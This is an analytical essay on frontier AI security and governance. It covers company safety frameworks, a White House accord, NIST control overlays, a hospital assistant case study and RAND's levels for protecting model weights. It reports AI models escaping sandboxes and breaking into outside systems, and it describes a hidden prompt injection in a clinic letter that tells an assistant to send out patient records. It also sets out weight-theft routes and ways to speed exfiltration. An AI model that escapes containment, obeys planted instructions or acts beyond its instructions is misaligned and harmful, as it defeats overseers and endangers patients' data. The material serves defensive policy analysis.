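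The rewrite of February 2026 went much further. Until then, the policy had publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe unless it had measures to keep the risk acceptable. The 2025 edition required the company to withdraw a model, or even delete its weights, if the safeguards weren't ready and no stopgap was adequate. Anthropic (2026) presented the new version as a way to keep what had worked and fix what hadn't. The policy now lists what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals and, separately, what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the second list unilaterally.

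Its reason is a collective action problem. If one careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace, and the careful one loses its chance to do safety research on the best models. OpenAI has a milder version of the same escape clause. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), it said it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, but that it would announce the change and keep its own protections stronger than the rival's.

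Whether this argument works depends on how similar the models are. If five companies have equally capable models and four of them have weak security, a spy will target one of the four, and the fifth company's expensive security protects only itself. If one company is clearly ahead, spies will target its weights, and its rivals' weak security is no excuse for its own. Anthropic accepts this and promises to delay development if it has a highly capable model and "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have one. If its competitors all have strong safety measures, it also promises to delay, if necessary, until its own measures match theirs. But it concedes that it will often not know whether either situation applies, so these promises may rarely bind. In other cases it says only that it would "strongly consider" a pause.

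Anthropic's recommendations for developers and its own commitments differ most on security. For models that could replace the rare experts needed to design new biological weapons, it recommends security at roughly RAND's fourth level, which is meant to withstand serious state attackers. Anthropic itself promises protection at least as strong as ASL-3, a standard that does not cover those attackers. Readers who agree with its recommendation should therefore be worried that its commitment is weaker.

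In exchange, the company must now publish Risk Reports, maintain a public roadmap of security and safety goals, and grade itself on those goals. At least 200 employees must see each Risk Report in full, staff can report violations anonymously, and an outside firm checks about once a year whether the company followed its own procedures. These duties make it harder for the company to neglect safety unnoticed. However, the yearly check doesn't cover whether the safeguards work, and outside review of a Risk Report is compulsory only if a body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for it, or if the report both covers a "highly capable" model and leaves out so much that outsiders can't judge it.

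"Highly capable" has a technical definition, which Anthropic has revised twice since February. A model qualifies if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if using AI to do AI research doubles the rate of progress, fitting two years of normal progress into one. If progress is normally ninefold a year, with a threefold gain from more computing and another threefold gain from better algorithms, the doubled rate would be 9 × 9, or 81-fold a year.

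In July 2026 Anthropic added that a model would not meet the threshold if its contribution only made up for a slowdown elsewhere. This is sensible because the threshold is meant to detect runaway acceleration. But it also means AI could greatly speed up research without triggering the requirement for outside review or the promises to delay.

Anthropic's record is mixed. Its definitions have become more exact, which suggests some of the earlier vagueness came from honest ignorance. But its promises about what it will do when a model crosses a threshold have become looser, and the company changed one of them just as a model was about to test it.

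### OpenAI's thresholds meet a dangerous model

OpenAI's 2023 framework had four levels, Low, Medium, High and Critical, and the 2025 revision kept only the top two. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* regrets the loss of the lower levels, which had helped readers compare models. It also mentions an earlier understanding that Critical meant "do not train further". *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* finds the new structure better but points out that OpenAI doesn't say how sure it must be that a safeguard works. This leaves OpenAI free to accept any amount of evidence, so the framework doesn't commit it to much.

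Events in the summer of 2026 tested this approach. A week and a half after the announcement about Astra, and a month after OpenAI's models broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI said it was preparing another version of the framework. It also paused reinforcement learning, training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on models bound for release, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses*. OpenAI's largest planned training run remained on hold after that. In September the company decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026).

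OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, which no law required, is among the best examples so far of a developer giving up something valuable under its own rules. But a Critical rating did not stop development for long. By November OpenAI had rated both GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol as Critical for cybersecurity, and it released them. The current framework allows this if the safeguards are sufficient, and OpenAI argues that defenders should have such models before attackers do. The safety of this arrangement therefore depends almost entirely on the safeguards.

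OpenAI described its safeguards on 18 November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) summarises the three stages: research, use by employees and release to the public. A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving from one stage to the next.

During research, the model trains in isolated computing environments without live internet access. Teams of OpenAI's own models try to escape these environments or reach the internet so that staff can find weaknesses first. If a research model escapes, the system alerts security staff and automatically pauses the work. Staff can also order a halt through a system called Control Room, which stops a model's output within 35 seconds, though a program can send many requests in that time. If Control Room fails, the most capable research models also stop.

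Before employees can use the model with the internet and company systems, OpenAI tests whether it behaves as intended and whether the monitors would detect it if it didn't. Before public release, OpenAI and outsiders run more tests, and staff review the alerts from internal use.

Most of these safeguards are controls, which are worth more than promises. The evidence that the controls work comes mainly from OpenAI, and part of it is discouraging. The company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October because a research model had used a configuration error to get limited internet access. The incident was both a failure of containment and a success for the monitors that caught it. OpenAI doesn't claim that its isolated environments are impossible to breach.

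OpenAI has also begun to describe what better evidence would look like. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, it argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be safety cases, the detailed, evidence-based arguments that the aviation and nuclear industries use. OpenAI described this as an aspiration and doubted that a safety case for AI could yet be as rigorous as one for a nuclear reactor.

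### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the name Trump prefers for AI. The six were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers of control:

1. The company monitors what its models can do and how they behave, during training and in use, and makes sure that they don't hack into other systems.
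2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and sees that the company acts on them.

Banks organise their risk controls in a similar way. On paper, the accord requires more than some signatories' own frameworks do. Anthropic's policy requires an outside check of procedures, and sometimes an outside opinion on a report, whereas an auditor under the accord would examine whether the controls themselves work. If the companies carried out the accord seriously, it would supply much of the assurance their frameworks lack.

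The accord creates no regulatory requirements and names no penalty for companies that don't follow it. It also doesn't specify what the auditor should test, what counts as passing, or whether the results will be public. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves.

The signatories and their allies disagree about how much the accord solves. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) reports that David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, treated the problem as largely solved because the companies were "accepting responsibility". Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that safety is how companies earn trust. Amodei called the accord only "a start". His view fits the text, which mentions that laws or regulations might eventually make sense. Basu sees the accord as Washington's decision to respond to a series of alarming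 safety failures with self-regulation.

People who reject self-regulation would find the same fault in the accord as in the frameworks. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy proposal, objects that companies decide "which models are dangerous" and how much protection is enough. It contrasts this with nuclear facilities, where the government defines the hazard categories and the safeguards required for each. Developers would reply that nobody outside the companies yet knows enough to define such categories and requirements for AI. That was a good reply in 2023, but it is less convincing now that the companies can name thresholds, sort their models by them and list the safeguards that each one needs.

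OpenAI now seems to accept part of this criticism. Around the beginning of December, it proposed that all leading developers adopt the same thresholds and show that their safeguards work before passing each one, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). Shared thresholds would address the worry that a company that holds back alone falls behind. The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model, but OpenAI did not specify where the threshold should be or what a developer would have to do to pass.

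## The case for applying ordinary security standards to AI

An AI model is software that runs on servers. People log in to it, and an intruder can reach it with a stolen password. Many security specialists therefore doubt that it needs a framework of its own. They think most of the harm comes from neglecting precautions that have been standard for decades. They would extend the existing standards to AI and add to them only where AI differs from other software.

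### Neglect of known precautions

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, makes this case most bluntly. In *EFF’s AI Cybersecurity Policy Framework*, McKinney and Python (2026) discuss tests in which AI models broke into outside systems, including Hugging Face and the website of Australia's healthcare system. They argue that the companies "could and should have taken" long-established precautions, and that most of the break-ins went unnoticed until long afterwards because of poor monitoring. Two months earlier, in *EFF to Lawmakers*, Hoffman-Andrews, Noble and Daly (2026) had named two of those precautions, monitoring and stronger sandboxing (running a program in an isolated environment). They want any new law to close gaps in existing law and address risks the incidents have already demonstrated.

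EFF is right about the remedies, but one of them, isolation, is harder than "basic" implies. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes models that got around controls intended to isolate them and then reached Hugging Face. So OpenAI had some isolation, but it wasn't strong enough. A sandbox that safely holds a billing program may not hold a model that is good at hacking. Security researchers have long studied hostile programs in sandboxes, but those programs rarely invent new ways out while they run.

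In October, the American agencies NIST, NSA and CISA drew a similar distinction in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which sets out ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test highly capable agents. The practices build on existing cybersecurity guidance but add a new category, the control incident, in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take. Unlike an ordinary security incident, which targets a computer system, a control incident originates from the AI system. The agencies advise companies to expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations frequently. Most of the measures they recommend are still familiar, such as limiting access, restricting network connections and rehearsing the response. This supports a modest version of EFF's claim, that the old precautions are right but companies must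 apply them much more strictly.

Others reach the same view by looking at the organisations under attack. *Don’t let AI distract from cybersecurity basics, officials and executives warn* (Geller, 2026) reports that American officials and executives said in September 2026 that simple attacks still did far more damage than attacks involving AI. Australia's government expects AI to shorten attacks from days to hours, yet it told its agencies to repair neglected fundamentals first. It also said they did not need the most advanced models to defend themselves (iTnews, *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI*). *Updating Cybersecurity Fundamentals for the Frontier AI Era*, by the Covington lawyers Skeath and Cooper-Ponte, finds that regulators' expectations about AI also mostly build on established practice.

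Developers partly agree that ordinary security standards should apply to AI. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that the leading developers set up, calls many conventional practices "no less foundational" for frontier AI in its *Issue Brief*, but wants additional ones for frontier AI's particular risks. OpenAI complains of insecure software, weak access controls and underfunded recovery. It has an obvious interest in pointing these out, since its models have just broken into other people's systems, but the problems are real and have lasted for decades.

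NIST states the view more calmly than EFF does. Its *COSAiS Use Cases* proposes to manage the risks of AI with "methods similar to those required for any type of software". The agency has spent two years working out what that means in practice.

### How the American documents fit together

NIST's Cybersecurity Framework lists outcomes that any organisation should achieve, whatever technology it uses. Version 2.0, from 2024, groups 106 specific outcomes, called subcategories, under six functions. Govern means that leaders set a policy and decide who is responsible. Identify means knowing what the organisation owns and what could go wrong with it. Protect covers safeguards such as access rules and training, Detect covers noticing an attack, Respond covers containing the damage, and Recover covers restoring service. One subcategory is that the organisation manages the identities and credentials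 of its users, services and hardware.

The Framework describes outcomes but not how to reach them. NIST covers that in a separate catalogue, Special Publication 800-53, which has more than a thousand controls and optional enhancements. Federal agencies must use the catalogue, and FedRAMP is based on it. NIST is adapting both documents to AI through the Cyber AI Profile, which suggests which of the Framework's outcomes matter most, and control overlays, which explain how to apply particular controls from the catalogue.

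A profile applies the Framework to a group with shared interests, and NIST has already made profiles for manufacturers, banks and telecommunications companies. The draft *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) has three focus areas. Secure is about protecting the AI systems that an organisation uses, which at a power company could include a model that balances loads. Defend is about using AI for the organisation's own security, for example to sort the company's security alerts. Thwart is about attackers who use AI, who might generate convincing fake emails to control-room staff.

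For each of the 106 outcomes, the draft proposes a priority from 1 (high) to 3 (foundational) in each area. Megas and colleagues admit that this ranking is subjective. Where they found nothing special about AI, they wrote "standard cybersecurity practices apply". How often that phrase appears is a rough measure of how much ordinary security practice covers AI. In the part on identity and access, it appears in the Secure area for four of the six outcomes. The two exceptions, both high priorities, are giving AI systems their own traceable identities and deciding what they may do.

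An overlay works at a finer level, as the annotated outline that NIST (2026) released in January shows. Staff match the known attacks on AI in the agency's taxonomy, by Vassilev and colleagues, to controls in the catalogue. They identify the controls that an organisation should already have and then adjust the selected ones to the use of AI. For example, the overlay extends least privilege, the rule that each user gets only the access needed for the job, to AI agents and other software. It suggests separate identities for the system that trains a model and the one that runs it, each with access only to particular datasets.

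The outline adds explanatory text to all 11 of its sample controls. It also gives one control a recommended setting, which is to scan for weaknesses after significant changes to a model. It doesn't change the wording of any of the 11 requirements. This is good evidence that AI can fit into the existing catalogue, but it comes from the easiest case, predictive AI. A predictive model, such as one that forecasts when a pump will fail, takes in measurements and returns numbers much as older software does.

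Four more use cases should follow, covering generative AI such as chatbots, single agents, several agents working together, and the security of AI developers themselves. All the overlays assume a system of "moderate" impact, the middle of three federal categories, in which a failure would do serious but not catastrophic harm. A grid control system could easily belong in the highest category and would then need more protection than the overlays provide. NIST has said it will revisit the assumption.

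Until October 2026, the project was called Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems, or COSAiS. It is now NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, or COSIS, because an executive order of 29 September told federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI". The new federal term covers even ordinary software, such as a program that sorts job applications, and the project's technical scope hasn't changed. Older documents keep their titles, so anyone looking for the guidance has to search for both names.

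| Document | Purpose | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity Framework 2.0 | Outcomes for any organisation | Final since 2024 |
| Cyber AI Profile (IR 8596) | Which outcomes matter most for AI | Preliminary draft of 16 December 2025; comments closed on 30 January 2026 |
| SP 800-53 | Catalogue of controls | Final; federal agencies must use it |
| Control overlays (IR 8605 and 8605A to D) | How to apply the controls to AI | Outline of the predictive AI overlay only; final versions planned for 2027 |
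| Taxonomy of attacks on agents (SP 2400-102) | Common names for attacks and defences | Draft of 9 November 2026; comments open until 18 December |

### What other frameworks add

Google published its Secure AI Framework (SAIF) in 2023. The first of its six elements is to extend an organisation's existing security foundations to AI, which is also NIST's starting point. SAIF's most useful addition is a map that shows where each risk enters as a company builds and runs a model, and whether the model's creator or its user should deal with it. For instance, a hospital can limit which records an assistant opens, but it can't clean the developer's training data.

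A framework from one company is awkward for its competitors to adopt. In 2024 Google, Microsoft, Amazon, OpenAI, Anthropic and others founded the Coalition for Secure AI under the standards organisation OASIS Open, and Google later donated the data behind its risk map. The coalition mostly contributes shared engineering, including work on signing models so customers can check that a file is the one the developer released.

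OWASP, a non-profit whose volunteers have ranked the main weaknesses of web applications since 2003, publishes similar lists for language models and agents. Prompt injection comes first on its 2025 list for language models. Another entry, "excessive agency", covers assistants with more permissions or independence than their task requires. A programmer can work through the lists in an afternoon, but the rankings depend heavily on expert judgement, so they do not show how often each weakness causes harm.

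MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the American government, describes the same problems from the attacker's side. Its ATLAS catalogue breaks attacks on AI into steps, such as learning about the target, gaining access to the model and extracting data, and includes real cases. Defenders can rehearse those steps against their own systems. Megas and colleagues cite ATLAS and OWASP throughout the draft Profile, so an organisation that uses the lists has already begun working towards NIST's outcomes.

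Britain's voluntary code of practice for the cyber security of AI, published in January 2025, sets out 13 principles that run from design to the end of a system's life. It assigns duties to developers, to businesses that deploy AI and to those who control the data. It covers disposal, which other guides tend to neglect. A hospital that replaces an AI assistant, for example, still has to deal with the patient data in the old one. The European standards body ETSI turned the code into a technical specification in 2025 and then into a European standard, EN 304 223. ETSI's version has about 70 provisions, which a buyer can copy into a contract and an auditor can check one by one. Companies don't have to follow it unless a customer or regulator requires them to.

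### A hospital's assistant, control by control

Suppose a hospital gives its doctors an AI assistant that can search patients' records, summarise them and save drafts to them. A vendor built the assistant on a developer's model. Before an appointment, a doctor asks it to summarise a patient's history and draft a referral. The assistant reads the patient's chart, including a letter from another clinic and messages the patient sent through the hospital's website.

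Identity controls are the easiest to apply because they carry over almost unchanged. Multi-factor authentication works as well for the doctor's login here as anywhere else. The assistant needs its own account so that staff can trace what it does, and hospitals already create such accounts for programs that pass laboratory results to the records system. Each entry in the access log should name the doctor as well as the assistant. Otherwise an investigator could see that one account had opened thousands of charts, but not for whom.

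Least privilege needs more thought. Any doctor might ask about any patient, so the simplest arrangement is to let the assistant read everything. Megas and colleagues warn that language models and agents may then reach data that the person asking could not. Programmers have called this the confused deputy problem since the 1980s: someone with few rights gets a program with many rights to act for them. The hospital can avoid it by giving the assistant the doctor's permissions, limited to one patient and one request. If the hospital holds 500,000 records, a successful attack on that request exposes one record instead of all of them. The assistant should also be able to draft an order but not sign it. The principle is old, but the hospital now has to set permissions for each task instead of each job.

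American hospitals must already log who opens which record. If they use an AI assistant, they also need to log the question, the documents it read, the version of the model, every command it issued, and what the doctor did with the answer. Without these entries, staff could see that a wrong dose appeared in a draft but not whether it came from the doctor, an old letter or the model. The practice of logging therefore applies to AI too, but the log becomes much larger and contains pieces of many patients' records, so it needs its own access rules and a deletion date. Even a complete log shows only what went into the model and what came out, and it may not explain why the model chose one answer over another.

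Supplier checks start with the usual contract, certificates and promise to report breaches. These apply to AI vendors too, but they were designed for software that behaves the same way until somebody changes the code. NIST warns in its January outline that even minor configuration changes can significantly alter a predictive model's behaviour, and a new version of a language model can change it far more. The hospital should therefore require notice of new versions and run its own tests before accepting them. If it tries 200 independent cases and none fails, it can be 95% confident only that the true failure rate is below about 1.5%, because 0.985^200 ≈ 0.05. At 1,000 requests a day, that still allows up to 15 failures daily, and the calculation assumes that the test cases resemble real ones. A digital signature can prove that nobody has changed a model since its developer signed it, but no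 comparable check can prove that the developer's model has no backdoor.

Ordinary security standards are not enough for input handling. Programs normally check that a date field contains a date and that a dose is a number within a sensible range, and the assistant's application should keep doing so. But the letter from the other clinic is free text, and someone could have added a line, in white type on a white page, telling the assistant to copy the patient's record into a message to an outside address. NIST's outline recommends checking a predictive model's input for system commands, much as programmers look for SQL injection. That comparison is less helpful for a language model, because programmers largely solved SQL injection by sending the command and the user's text to the database separately, and language models have no such separation. An attacker can also phrase an instruction in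 endless ways. Filters and better training stop many of these attacks, but not all.

NIST also proposes that the overlay restrict input to trusted sources, but this would stop the hospital's assistant from reading letters from outside, which is part of its purpose. The hospital has to assume that some hidden instructions will work and limit what they can achieve. It can block the assistant from sending anything outside the hospital and require a doctor to approve each change to a record. *Policies and Safeguards for the Safe Use of AI*, from Health-ISAC, a body through which health organisations share security information, includes a sample policy that requires human review of AI outputs in clinical work. A tired doctor may still approve a bad draft, so the block on outgoing messages is the stronger protection.

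Hospitals already prepare for computer failures by keeping backups and practising working on paper, and they can prepare for the failure of an AI assistant in the same way. Megas and colleagues add recovery steps for AI: reducing the model's access, using the logs to find the fault, and restoring an earlier version of the model and perhaps of its data. But the hospital usually doesn't possess the model, and the developer may have withdrawn the earlier version, so the contract has to specify how long old versions remain available.

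A harder case is an assistant that writes slightly wrong medication lists into 900 charts over three weeks. Restoring last month's backup would remove the errors, but also three weeks of genuine treatment notes. Staff would have to find and correct each entry by hand, which is feasible only if the system has labelled everything the assistant wrote. Other clinical software has caused similar trouble, but its errors usually follow a pattern that a programmer can search for, while a language model's errors may not.

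### Too many documents

Hospital security officers have plenty of guidance to draw on. Paubox's *HSCC cybersecurity releases AI cyber governance framework for healthcare* describes a guide published in May 2026 by the Health Sector Coordinating Council, a coalition of nearly 500 health organisations. The HIPAA Journal reports that the guide is 87 pages long and that hospitals should use it alongside their existing governance and a broader AI programme. The guide includes a threat-modelling template, an incident response plan and a table that matches OWASP's list to healthcare controls. The UK government's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* refers readers to further guidance from British, American and Singaporean agencies.

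The American Fintech Council's *Joint Trade Association Letter on AI-Driven Cybersecurity Risk* asks the American government to build on existing guidance and not to duplicate or fragment it. Overlapping guidance does less harm than it seems to, because the documents mostly recommend the same measures, and tables like the Council's let an organisation do the work once. A large bank has staff to maintain such tables, but a rural hospital may struggle to do so because it may have only one person for all its computer security.

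Inconsistent vocabulary is a more serious problem. Participants at a January workshop on the draft Profile asked for consistent terms (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026, *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop*). Britain's code uses "system operator" for a business that deploys AI, but in the electricity industry a system operator runs the grid. A utility that put the British wording into a contract could leave both sides unsure who had promised what.

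### Voluntary use

The Profile does not bind private companies, and NIST tells organisations they may use "as many – or as few" of the overlays' suggestions as they like. Many companies prefer voluntary measures. In May 2026, trade associations from energy, finance, healthcare and other sectors asked the administration to work with developers and infrastructure operators on voluntary practices (Salivio, 2026, *US trade groups call for AI cyber risk coordination*). If EFF is right that companies neglected precautions they had known about for years, another optional list may not change their behaviour.

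Voluntary standards often acquire force later. Customers demand certificates before they buy, and the Pentagon writes a NIST standard into its contracts with suppliers. Since 2021, American law has required the health department, when it decides on penalties after a breach, to consider whether the hospital had followed recognised security practices, including NIST's, for the previous year. That gives the hospital a financial reason to adopt the Framework. It offers less help with the assistant, because NIST's guidance on AI is still in draft.

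### Drafts slower than the technology

NIST first planned to publish a draft overlay early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025. By January it had an outline and a new target of April to June 2026 for the first full drafts. On 2 December the project page still listed the January outline as the newest overlay text, so companies had no full overlay to follow. The December 2025 draft of the Profile also seems to be the latest, although NIST had planned another for 2026. Anthropic revised its own policy far more often in the same year, though frequent revision isn't always better.

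NIST made the delay worse by starting with predictive AI and leaving the volume on agents until last. NIST (2026) released its draft taxonomy of attacks on agents in November, after a summer in which agents had broken into real systems. The overlay outline refers to the 2025 edition of the taxonomy, so some of the matching between attacks and controls may need revision before anyone uses it. More than 400 people attended a May workshop on AI incidents, and NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists, among the work still to do, an update of the agency's general guide to incident response, which was last revised in April 2025.

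Defenders of ordinary standards can answer that the most important controls change slowly. The advice to limit access, keep logs and test backups is older than language models, and the hospital can follow it today without waiting for an overlay. Participants in the January workshop were also concerned about the Profile's stability, since an organisation can't rebuild its security programme every few months. NIST partly addresses that concern by leaving the Framework alone and putting the AI material in separate documents that it can revise more often. The delay therefore matters little where AI resembles other software. It matters most with agents, because an organisation that buys one now must decide for itself which actions the agent may take without a person's approval.

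## The case for protecting model weights against states

Ordinary security works partly because most attackers give up on a well-defended target and look for an easier one. But a foreign intelligence service that wants a particular company's model may keep trying for years. This persistence is the main reason to put protecting model weights first.

### Why stolen weights are so dangerous

Once a thief has copied a model's weights, nobody can recall the copy, and the thief can run the model without the developer's filters, account checks or jailbreak fixes. The weights still carry the model's training to refuse harmful requests, but *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) notes that a thief can remove this training and keep the model's abilities.

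A thief also avoids most of the cost of developing a model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites estimates of $78 million for training GPT-4 and less than half a cent for running it on a thousand tokens. Training requires data, expertise and thousands of processors, while using stolen weights requires only some computing power and knowledge of the model's architecture, which a thief might work out from the weights.

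Because a single theft is permanent, a company that stops 99 thieves out of 100 has still lost its model. The case for state-level protection is therefore that security must match the strongest attacker likely to try. Its weak point is whether states are likely to try. Neither of RAND's two examples of leaked frontier models, from Meta in 2023 and the French company Mistral in 2024, is known to have involved a state. RAND replies that public cases are a poor guide, since national-security experts told its researchers that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. That is plausible, but outsiders can't check it. The evidence that states want AI secrets in general is firmer. An American court convicted a former Google engineer of stealing thousands of pages of them for China's benefit.

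### RAND's five levels

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and listed 38 ways to steal weights. Many are ordinary, such as exploiting out-of-date software or guessing passwords. Others include bribing an employee, getting a spy hired, reading signals that equipment leaks, and staging an armed break-in. Some tools are cheap, such as a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a device.

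The experts scored how feasible each method was for five classes of attacker, from amateurs to the best-resourced states. Eight methods were probably out of reach for criminals and insiders but feasible for states, so a company that plans only for criminals might ignore all eight.

Closing one route to the weights does little about the others. Suppose a thief has five independent routes, each with a 10% chance of success. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41%. Closing one route completely lowers that chance only to about 34%.

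RAND then described the security needed against each class of attacker. Each level includes everything in the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | Multi-factor authentication, access controls, software updates |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, logs of sensitive access, outside reviews |
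| SL3 | Crime syndicates, corporate spies, disgruntled employees | Approval by several people, interfaces that resist copying, two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | Hardware limits on outgoing data, confidential computing, four layers |
| SL5 | The few operations that the most capable states put first | Stored weights on a completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight layers |

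An SL4 system "can likely thwart" its attackers, but RAND is more cautious about SL5, the highest level, where a system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most of its attackers. In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 could not be achieved at the time and expected that achieving it would require help from national-security agencies.

The levels summarise expert opinion, and the experts agreed much more about the lower ones. On the highest levels, some thought the SL3 measures would stop everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND also doesn't say which level any model needs, so a developer or government has to decide that separately.

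### Attempts to reach the top level

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, wants developers to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. Its draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is designed to defend against an attacker equivalent to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, who spend years and up to $1 billion on one operation. Like NIST's work on AI, the draft is an overlay on the SP 800-53 catalogue, so even the most demanding proposal starts from ordinary security controls.

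The draft puts the developer's work on a network with no outside connections. On that network, "weight enclaves" hold the most sensitive models, each in a single building. Only tested and signed code can run in an enclave. The rooms follow American rules for handling secret intelligence: no windows unless safety codes require them, no wireless devices, shielding against leaked radio signals, and at least two authorised people present at all times.

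This design is for models that a developer uses internally, mainly to automate AI research. A utility's engineers could not query a model on a network with no outside connections. RAND said in 2024 that models serving customers would need new hardware to meet SL5. The models that hospitals and power companies use are therefore the furthest from getting the most dependable protection.

Gekker and colleagues think private companies could reach SL3 in about a year and SL4 in two to three years, but that SL5 would take at least five years and active government support. Starting from early 2026, SL5 would arrive in 2031 or later, two or three years after the Task Force's target. Thiergart and colleagues cite OpenAI's expectation of automated researchers by 2028, so the models that most need SL5 could arrive well before it does. The think tank IFP has proposed a national effort over two to three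 years, starting with small prototypes. Full-scale secure data centres would then need "tens of billions" of dollars.

Developers seem to be around SL3. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 commentary, puts them there, although Gekker and colleagues' timetable treats SL3 as still to come, and neither cites an audit. The commentary points to lapses at Anthropic, including an incident in April 2026 in which unauthorised users were able to use the unreleased Mythos Preview model through a contractor's access. Using a model is different from taking its weights, but a company that struggles to control ordinary access is far from being able to stop a state.

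Proving that defences meet SL5 would also be hard. According to Gekker and colleagues, no commercial testing firm can fully imitate the strongest states, so a developer would need government hackers to test its defences. Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI developers, and the paper discloses that the company could profit from the recommendations. Still, the experts consulted for the paper ranked a national deterrence strategy, which would threaten consequences for theft or sabotage, above every technical measure.

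### The main controls

The simplest control is to keep fewer copies of the weights and let fewer people access them. One copy on a badly protected server can make the protections on the others useless. Most staff only need to send the model questions or run approved experiments, which they can do through a restricted interface instead of direct access. Some of RAND's experts wanted to limit authorisation to the low tens of people, while others thought that neither feasible nor justified.

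Two-person approval reduces the risk from employees who remain authorised. Suppose each has a 1% chance of being a spy. Among 50 authorised employees, the chance of at least one spy is about 39%, but the chance of at least two is about 9%. Cutting the number of authorised employees to 20 lowers these figures to 18% and 1.7%. The calculation assumes that spies don't recruit their colleagues, though a determined agency would try to have them do so.

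Confidential computing protects weights while a chip is using them. Encryption protects files in storage and in transit, but a processor normally has to decrypt data to work on it, and an intruder who controls the computer can then read it. With confidential computing, the chip first sends a signed statement of what code it is running. A separate system checks the statement and releases the decryption key only if the code is on an approved list. The chip then decrypts the weights in a protected area that the rest of the computer can't read, and encrypts its results before they leave.

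RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the right next step, though it wasn't ready for production in 2024. Chipmakers and cloud companies now sell versions of it, and Gekker and colleagues report that Microsoft is working with OpenAI, and Amazon with Anthropic, to use it for models that serve customers. But Thiergart and colleagues point out that Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depend on a protected area in the computer's main processor, and that chipmakers' security guarantees don't cover physical attacks. An attacker might also extract data by combining several operations that are each allowed.

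A more ambitious idea is a secure weight module, a sealed device that stores the weights and does all the model's computing. It would have no operating system and would accept only the few commands needed to answer a query. It could also erase its contents if someone opened it. This design would give attackers much less to exploit, but it is probably several years away. Leading firms estimate that developing tamper resistance against states would by itself take between 18 months and four years.

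### What a limit on outgoing data buys

Frontier weights are very large files, while the answers that a model sends out are small. A developer can therefore restrict how fast data leaves the computers that hold the weights. The time needed to copy them is

time = size of the weights ÷ rate at which data can leave

Transferring a terabyte over a connection of 10 gigabits a second takes about 13 minutes, so it could finish before anyone on duty has read the first alert. At one megabyte a second, it takes about 11.6 days.

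The slower rate is still enough for about 170,000 words of plain text a second, but it makes a quiet theft much slower. A thief who uses the whole allowance will crowd out legitimate traffic, and somebody should notice. Stealing the model with only 1% of the allowance, to stay hidden, takes more than three years, by which time the model will be out of date.

However, the thief can shorten the 11.6-day transfer. Storing each weight with a quarter of the original precision cuts it to 2.9 days, with some loss of quality. Splitting the full-precision weights across ten exits, each with the same limit, cuts it to just over a day. A busy public service may also need a higher limit, and at 100 megabytes a second the thief could take a terabyte in less than three hours. The limit is most useful if someone is watching the traffic and has the authority to cut it off.

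An intruder who takes over the software that enforces the limit can raise it, so RAND and the Task Force want the limit built into hardware. Anthropic announced "preliminary" limits in May 2025 as one of more than 100 controls. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, Anthropic enforces its limits in the network, which is progress towards SL4 but falls short of it.

Even a perfect limit on the rate of outbound data doesn't stop someone from carrying a disk out of the building. It also doesn't protect small secrets, since a 10-megabyte file of training code leaves in ten seconds. The limit can obstruct legitimate work too, because developers that train one model across several data centres have to exchange updates that may be as large as the model. A single terabyte-sized exchange would take 11.6 days. Thiergart and colleagues suggest moving encrypted disks between sites, perhaps daily,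 but concede that such training might be infeasible. RAND's experts argued heatedly about these limits, with some calling them incredibly useful and others calling them both ineffective and harmful to legitimate work.

### Insiders, slower research and copied answers

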